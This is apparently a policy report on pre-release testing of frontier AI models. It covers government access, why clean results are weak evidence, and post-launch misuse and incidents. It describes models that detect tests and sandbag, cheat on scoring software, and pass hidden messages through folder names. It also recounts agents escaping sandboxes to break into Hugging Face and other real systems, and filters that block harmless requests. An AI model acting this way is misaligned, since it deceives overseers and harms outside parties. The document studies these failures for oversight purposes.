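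The UK has a specialist testing body, the AI Security Institute. The chairs of the EU code cited it as an example for recruitment, noting that it had hired leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without having any regulation to enforce. Its access to unreleased models has depended on agreements with developers. In late 2024, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with its US counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both joint reports came out after the models had launched. The companies therefore had expert advice in time to use it, but the public started using the models without knowing what the testers had found.

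### What each authority has, and when

The table assumes a large developer that has released earlier models, signed the EU code and follows the standard schedules. The rows for New York and Illinois show what information their officials will have once the laws are fully in force.

| Authority | 30 days before release | 14 days before | Release day | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Earlier summaries on internal use | The same | The public report | A newer summary on internal use; any incident reports |
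| New York | As California, plus the company's registration | The same | The public report | As California, plus anything new regulations require |
| Illinois | As New York, plus the latest redacted audit | The same | The public report, with machine-readable summaries | As California, plus a new audit if one was due |
| EU AI Office | Earlier Model Reports, with their outlooks; usually notice that the new model exists | The safety framework, which may arrive up to a week later | The full Model Report, or an interim one | The full report and any updates; any incident reports |
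| US government | The model itself, if the developer agrees | The same | Its own test results; the public report | The same |
| UK government | The model itself, if the developer agrees | The same | Its own test results; the public report | The same |

The authorities that can compel developers to report test results get them around launch day or later. Other authorities may see the model itself before launch, but only if the developer cooperates. A developer with something to hide could therefore refuse to share its model and still meet every deadline in the reporting laws.

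If developers had to file their reports 30 days earlier, the reports might describe faults that no longer exist and miss new ones, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 days before release. A brief early notice of serious findings, followed by the full report at launch, would avoid most of this problem. The EU already accepts an interim report when a company needs more time, and could ask for one before launch instead.

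### What early access has led to

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public case of officials changing a model's release in advance. OpenAI at first limited the release at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026. Officials must have known about the model before its general release, but the request alone does not show that their own tests had found a danger. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High risk for both biology and cybersecurity, so officials may have acted on the company's assessment.

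The government took its most forceful step after a release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. The order followed the apparent failure of Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests that officials were reacting to events rather than to a report filed before launch.

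The case shows that a government can act quickly without a special AI law. But the government acted after launch, so Anthropic's customers lost the models for 19 days. If officials had found the weakness in a review before launch, they could have asked for stronger safeguards before customers depended on the models.

The action against Anthropic may also have increased the pressure on developers to accept a voluntary review. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer that declines a review now knows that the Commerce Department might later remove its model from the market. Lawfare's phrase "de facto" licensing seems fair. This pressure probably gives officials access to models they would not otherwise see. However, the arrangement lacks the published criteria and appeal process that a formal licensing system would normally have. As a result, a company cannot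 easily tell what it must fix, and the public cannot tell whether officials intervened because of a real danger, excessive caution or politics.

California has responded to the events of 2026 by seeking more power. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, his administration published recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

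The announcement of these proposals cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, along with concern about AI that builds better AI. The proposals did not come from anything a developer had reported about misuse before a release. Nearly eleven months after SB 53 took effect, accidents were driving California's policy more visibly than the assessments the law required developers to publish.

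The proposals would fix part of the problem. Under SB 53, officials who learned of a dangerous model could do little about it, and a power to shut it down would change that. Independent testing at every stage could also uncover faults well before launch, but the state will benefit only if the testers have to tell officials as well as the developer. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before launch, and no state reporting law required anyone to tell the government.

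## Why a clean result does not show that a model is safe

Officials who receive an assessment in time still have to decide how far to trust it, and a clean result is harder to judge than a worrying one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication" that the model could develop new ways of attacking computer systems. The model may lack this ability, or Anthropic's tests may have failed to bring it out.

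Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed with the tools, instructions and effort the testers gave it. Someone else might succeed with the same model by connecting it to better software or training it a little further.

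Barnett and Thiergart challenge two assumptions that developers usually make when they rely on clean results. The first is that if a model shows no sign of an ability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see a milder version of an ability, called a precursor, before any model has the dangerous version.

The argument is weaker for misuse than for a model that acts on its own account, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. A model acting alone might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out, but a criminal can use only the abilities he manages to draw out himself. Testers therefore only need to be better than he is at finding dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, and that testers can probably outdo an amateur. They doubt that testers can match a hostile government, whose skills are secret. If a developer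 publishes the model's weights, attackers have much the same access as the testers, for as long as they like.

### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

A failed test is still some evidence of safety. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to catch the ability if the model had it. Suppose experts think there is an even chance that a model could help with a certain attack, and suppose the test never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should change their estimate as follows:

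| Chance that the test catches a real ability | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |

A clean result on the best of these tests lets the experts be fairly confident that the model is safe, but they learn almost nothing from one on the worst. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a clean result is not strong evidence, which is right for the lower rows but too sweeping for the top one. But they point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full capabilities, so a developer can't be sure which row applies.

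A test can miss an ability because testers don't try often enough. Suppose a model succeeds at some task 1% of the time. The chance that 20 independent trials all fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a team that runs 20 trials will usually see no successes. If attackers make 1,000 attempts at the same task, about ten will succeed.

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 14%. So after 20 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about one time in seven.

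| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

A developer can run most automated tests 300 times, but nobody can put 300 virologists through a two-day exercise. An official who reads that a model "failed" a test therefore needs to know how many attempts the test included.

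Low success rates matter most when an attacker can check the results easily. A hacker can run each piece of code and see whether it works, so a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Someone growing a virus might spend weeks on each try without learning which step went wrong.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, and that the test resembles what attackers will do. A model that fails because it lacks one piece of information may fail all 3,000 trials, then succeed immediately for an attacker who supplies that information. Running more trials makes testers less likely to miss a rare success by chance, but it doesn't make up for a poorly chosen task.

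### Getting the best out of a model

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of weak elicitation from hacking tests in 2024. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Google researchers on Project Naptime then built better software around the same model. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, so the first test had understated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

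Comparable figures for current models are scarce. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 88.8 on one benchmark when working alone and 91.9 when several copies divided the work. The gain is small, but a model that already scores 88.8 has little room to improve. We can therefore infer little from this gain about how much extra computing power would help on a task the model usually fails, and a clean result would come from that kind of task.

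A test's result also depends on who uses the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. That expert may have used the model badly or judged it more strictly. If Anthropic had hired only that expert, its chemistry result would have looked clean.

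Faulty software can also worsen a model's test results. Participants in a later exercise with Mythos 5.2 reported "significant operational issues", according to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic thought that some of these came from its products and tools rather than the model. No team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring, but a software update might raise the scores.

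Even routine changes to a test can alter the results. After Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if a new implementation can move a score by four points, a score four points below a danger level does not clearly show that the model is below that level.

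### Whether warning signs come first

A clean result is even weaker evidence that the next model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways in which a precursor ability can fail to give the hoped-for warning of a dangerous one. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of tests. Or there may be no gap, because a single improvement produces both at once. Developers can't rule this out by tracking the computing power used in training, since better algorithms or tools can also make a model more capable.

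In 2026, warning signs did come first in cybersecurity, but not by much. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that two of the models could find flaws and pieces of exploits but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves, so it rated them below Critical. The pieces of exploits were the kind of precursor that developers hope to see. About two months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

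Results changed even faster in tests of propaganda, where Anthropic measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5, tested without safeguards, "remained well below" the ability to run such an operation alone. On 1 September, it reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's danger levels for manipulation.

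These models belong to different product lines, so the 39 days between the reports do not measure how fast one model improved. Anthropic also classed the September result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. But a reader of the July report would have had little reason to expect the issue to return so soon.

Scores can also jump from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model. In its August risk report, Anthropic said one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models was that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

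In biology, progress has looked steadier. After the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, but wanted to know what number would have triggered it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His criticism seems fair, since a rising estimate gives no warning unless a particular level is set as the trigger.

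Unexpected capabilities are less dangerous when the concern is misuse than when it is a model acting on its own. If a new model is better at designing weapons than expected, its developer can still find this out in testing and not release it. A poor forecast mainly gives the developer less time to prepare safeguards, and someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company before the safeguards are ready.

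### Models that can tell they are being tested

Some difficulties come from the models rather than the testers. In *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien explains that leading models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or it may sandbag, doing badly on purpose to hide an ability.

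If a model refuses dangerous requests only when it detects a test, the developer will overestimate how well its safeguards prevent misuse. If it deliberately underperforms on tests of its knowledge of pathogens, the developer may decide that it doesn't need strong safeguards, and a user whose requests don't look like a test might then get its full help.

The evidence that models recognise tests is now strong. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity appeared "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its answers or visible reasoning.

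When the model suspected a test, it sometimes behaved well and sometimes complied with a request it should have refused, apparently because it thought the situation was fake. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Anthropic found these cases mostly in an early version of the model, among conversations already flagged as concerning, so they do not show how common the behaviour is.

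Anthropic reported that in 43% of the conversations in its behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested both that it suspected a test and that the suspicion affected a specific choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the model's choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the audit less because the model behaved better when it suspected a test, or more because it behaved worse when it thought the situation wasn't real.

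A small experiment by another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the model's rate of cheating without that notice by a factor of nearly five. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single artificial task involving cheating, not weapons, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

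There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In laboratory experiments, some models have scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Nobody has shown that a model did this in a real pre-release test of its ability to help with weapons, but it would be hard to show. *Propensities Please* (2026), a paper on exposing models that fake good behaviour, explains that sandbagging can be measured only against a model's true ability, which may be unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions that they already know the model can answer, but a developer testing a new model for dangerous abilities can't, because it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

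Anthropic looks for sandbagging in the transcripts of its tests. For Mythos 5.1, it had another model grade a random sample of 500 transcripts from biology tests of a version with safeguards off and 300 from hacking tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. By the same arithmetic as before, visible sandbagging is unlikely to have occurred in more than about 0.6% of the biology tests or 1% of the hacking tests.

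In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected to an earlier check of this kind because it depends on the model revealing its intentions in reasoning that the developer can read. As he describes Anthropic's position, the check can work even if the model doesn't do this every time, because a model is unlikely to sandbag often without ever revealing its intentions. That argument is reasonable for a model that reasons openly, but it gets weaker as models learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested.

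### Three answers from one test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone on software and AI research, and the test broke down completely. The test did not cover biological weapons or other misuse, but the same difficulty could arise in a hacking test.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

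| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, but counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

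Cheating is a problem for Barnett and Thiergart's argument too, because it makes successes less trustworthy. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its tests of ability. A model that gets hold of the answers has not shown that it can do the task, so a high score isn't a secure lower bound on ability until someone has checked how the model got it. In a hacking test, though, breaking into the test environment may itself be a sign of dangerous skill.

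METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was sensible, but it assumed that progress would continue roughly as before, whereas a test should be able to catch a sudden jump.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's models. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a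 questionnaire and an interview with an employee. As models become too capable for outsiders' tests to find their limits, outsiders have to depend more on what developers tell them.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to hide it. In peralice's wider set of tests five months later, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model. Part of that may be real improvement, but the drop from 34% to 7% is a reason to question how much of it is.

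### How far developers can repair the problem

Testing a version of the model without safeguards removes one common cause of misleadingly low scores. With safeguards in place, results can be hard to interpret, as outside testers found with the public version of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's filters kept prompts that looked risky from reaching the model. Some testers received refusals, which they could count as failures. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

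A safeguards-off version avoids most of this. It also gives testers an advantage over criminals, who have to get past the safeguards first, though Barnett and Thiergart warn that the advantage disappears if someone steals the model. But Anthropic found that its safeguards-off version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though it did not think this affected its conclusions. That version was also an earlier one, so some of its scores may differ from the finished model's.

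Developers can go further and train a copy of the model on the dangerous task. This should make up for poor prompting, and it makes sandbagging harder because it pushes the model towards correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws. It cannot work for an attack that nobody has invented, because there are no examples to train on. Extra training can therefore strengthen a clean result much more for known weapons than for new ones, which Anthropic's higher threshold covers. It also leaves the developer with an unusually dangerous copy to protect.

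A safety margin allows for abilities that testers fail to draw out. The developer sets the alarm below the level it considers dangerous, so that a somewhat underestimated model will still trigger it. This works if the developer knows roughly how large the underestimate could be. Suppose a company in 2024 had considered a 50% success rate on those software flaws dangerous and had set its alarm at 25%. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5%, would not have triggered it. To catch that model, the company would have had to set the alarm at 5% or lower, a tenth of the dangerous level, and an alarm that sensitive would probably go off for many harmless models too. More measurements of how much current models improve with better tools would help companies base their margins on evidence rather than instinct.

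None of these measures deals fully with models that recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers, at least when looking for deception. Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1 supports this, since it uncovered suspicions that the model never put into words. But the translations of internal activity are produced by AI and may be wrong. Finding no sign of deception inside a model also does not show that there is none.

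The most robust option is to protect a model whose safety is in doubt as if it were dangerous, as Anthropic did at its lower biological threshold with Mythos 5 and again with Mythos 5.1. Clean results are still weak evidence of safety, but the choice of safeguards no longer depends on them. The company would choose the same safeguards even if the tests were too few, the prompts too weak or the model dishonest.

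Anthropic partly extended this approach to the higher threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level, but still applied the expanded limits on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5, so an error in that judgement would do less damage. However, these limits also prevent legitimate users from doing useful work with the model. Anthropic acknowledged a similar drawback in cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's filters would continue to block some harmless requests. This approach also makes the case for safety depend on the safeguards, and a failure to break them in testing has the same weaknesses as any other clean result.

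Treating an unclear result as a positive one doesn't help with dangers missing from the company's list, because the company has no test results for them. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that humans would miss.

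## Risks that came to light only through accidents and use

Developers test a model before outsiders have used it, so even a perfect test misses much of what determines how much harm the model does. Testers can imitate a novice or a spy, but they don't know who will try to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers that few testers would have thought to imitate, including two undergraduates who helped run an espionage campaign based in China and a criminal who got an AI vendor's access keys by manipulating its automated test environment.

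Testers also can't connect a model to tools that nobody has built yet, or reproduce all the defences it will meet. A real company may be better defended than a practice network, or may have left a weak password in place for years. After launch, the developer may change the model or the filters around it. Developers can learn how these things affect a model's risks only by watching what happens once people use it.

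### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's models write and run software, to hack into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

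The attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed that they worked for real security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at several operations per second when it was busiest.

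People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Because of these approvals, even this campaign might fall outside the cyberattack clause in California's SB 53, which applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight.

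Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it told them.

Anthropic did not name the model, so outsiders cannot compare the campaign with a particular system card. Its most capable models at the time were in the Claude 4 family. For that family's first system card, from May 2025, Anthropic tested hacking mostly through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had started running cybersecurity tests only in February 2025, with 40 such challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its safety policy set danger thresholds for biological weapons but not for hacking.

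Those challenges showed how hard a puzzle the model could solve, but the attackers didn't need it to solve especially hard ones. They used ordinary open-source hacking tools and gained an advantage by running many fairly simple steps quickly and in parallel. Anthropic likewise found that, among 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised the model's work rather than for their technical skill.

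Anthropic had already found criminals directing break-ins with Claude earlier that summer. It expected the practice to develop but was struck by how quickly it did. Monitoring revealed that the danger had reached an unexpected level, by a route that the capture-the-flag tests did not measure, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

### Misuse in 2026

The best-documented serious case of 2026 involved an espionage group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic published technical traces that other defenders can look for on their own systems. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, two months before Anthropic's report, so the evidence doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

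The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

AI's contribution was speed in getting around defences. The attackers' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malicious software and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. In the past, each new detection forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools. A test against fixed defences can't measure this advantage, because it depends on how fast the defenders respond.

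The attackers ran a serious espionage campaign with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic considered safe enough to sell with lighter protection than its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have escaped notice.

In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security made public a breach of Mexican government agencies. Its researchers say a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies, Live Science reports. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).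 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model.

In biology, monitoring provides some evidence about who is seeking help, which tests of a model cannot provide. Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, though it did not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a more permissive rival model for requests that Claude would refuse.

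A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which gave mainly clerical help. This result fits the company's earlier tests, which had found its 2025 models far from able to help a skilled person do dangerous research.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Figures like these could eventually improve estimates of how many people attempt an attack, which are now mostly guesses. But Anthropic publishes selected cases and, as Martin points out, does not disclose how much misuse it detects overall.

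### Tests that broke into real systems

In July 2026, a safety test caused harm. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It had switched off the usual filters, according to its technical report. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task) was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. On 8 July, some began leaving one another messages in the names of its folders, and exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, might hold material useful for their tasks. By 13 July they had used login details they found online, together with previously unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and download four private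 code repositories.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

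OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 had given only a partial warning. The company had rated Sol below its Critical level for hacking because the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. That rating may have been accurate for a single agent, but a single agent's score is a poor guide to what hundreds can do when they cooperate. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

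Fortune (2026) reported that Sol was OpenAI's most powerful public model when the company disclosed the incident. But the internal model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. An assessment done only before release would not have covered it.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion, but OpenAI didn't connect this to its own tests until 20 July.

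OpenAI's disclosure the next day prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents within days and reported them on 30 July. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after a much wider search had found no other case as severe. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

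| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
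| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

The first three incidents that Anthropic reported mostly involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They showed little about hacking ability that earlier tests had not, but they showed that real defences can be worse than those in a practice network. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

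The models' recklessness was more surprising. Anthropic had described milder examples in earlier system cards, but its testing before release had not revealed anything this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

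Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable, and in September Anthropic judged its behaviour misaligned.

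Such incidents can happen without a misconfiguration. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this model, too, was running without its cyber safeguards.

No person was trying to cause harm in these incidents, so they were not misuse, but a criminal who stole an unprotected copy of one of these models could use the same abilities. Ordinary customers would have found it harder to repeat the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the main incidents.

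The incidents also make tests harder to design. A test with real internet access better shows how a model would behave in the world, but the model might cause real harm during the test.

### Refusals that change after launch

The safeguards on a public product may change after the developer tests them. When SecureBio repeated its BioTIER test of biology prompts on models already in use, some results changed considerably.

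| Model | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Risky prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Risky prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The share of risky prompts that Grok did not refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20% in about a month, an increase of nearly three-quarters, though the drop in its refusal rate looks modest. For Gemini, the same share fell by more than half. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 became much more useful to biologists while still refusing about 99% of the risky prompts.

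These changes seem to come from the filters around the models, because SecureBio saw changes in how often the developers' systems blocked a request before the model could answer. Developers can adjust these filters at any time without retraining the model.

SecureBio can detect a change only after it has happened, and a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts does not measure how many real attackers succeed. But repeating the test costs little compared with a laboratory trial, and it can reveal a weakened safeguard before anyone is known to have exploited it. Developers could run the same test after every filter update and publish the results.

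### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Its text can be identical to a legitimate message, because the harm comes from the link or attachment, which the model may never see. A model that refused to write any email a criminal could use would be almost useless.

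Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, in places such as email scanners and web browsers. They still see a use for testers who act as attackers, but mainly to warn defenders early so they can prepare.

A Chinese espionage group succeeded in using Claude partly because it split its work into small jobs that each looked innocent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over many smaller sessions. After two cases involving toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such research. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

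Companies' capability thresholds assume that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, anyone offering it to the public would need to worry about that ability, whatever most customers wanted the model for. Defences outside the model would help, but they would have to work nearly every time. An email scanner that misses one phishing message in a thousand is still very useful, but a single missed pandemic virus could kill millions before a vaccine was ready.

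The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Hundreds of agents broke into a professionally run company without a malicious user directing them, which makes it hard to regard their abilities as harmless in themselves. But they were running without filters, had access to a shared service full of exploitable flaws, and had been given tasks they could not complete honestly. The same models would probably have done much less damage in a properly isolated environment.

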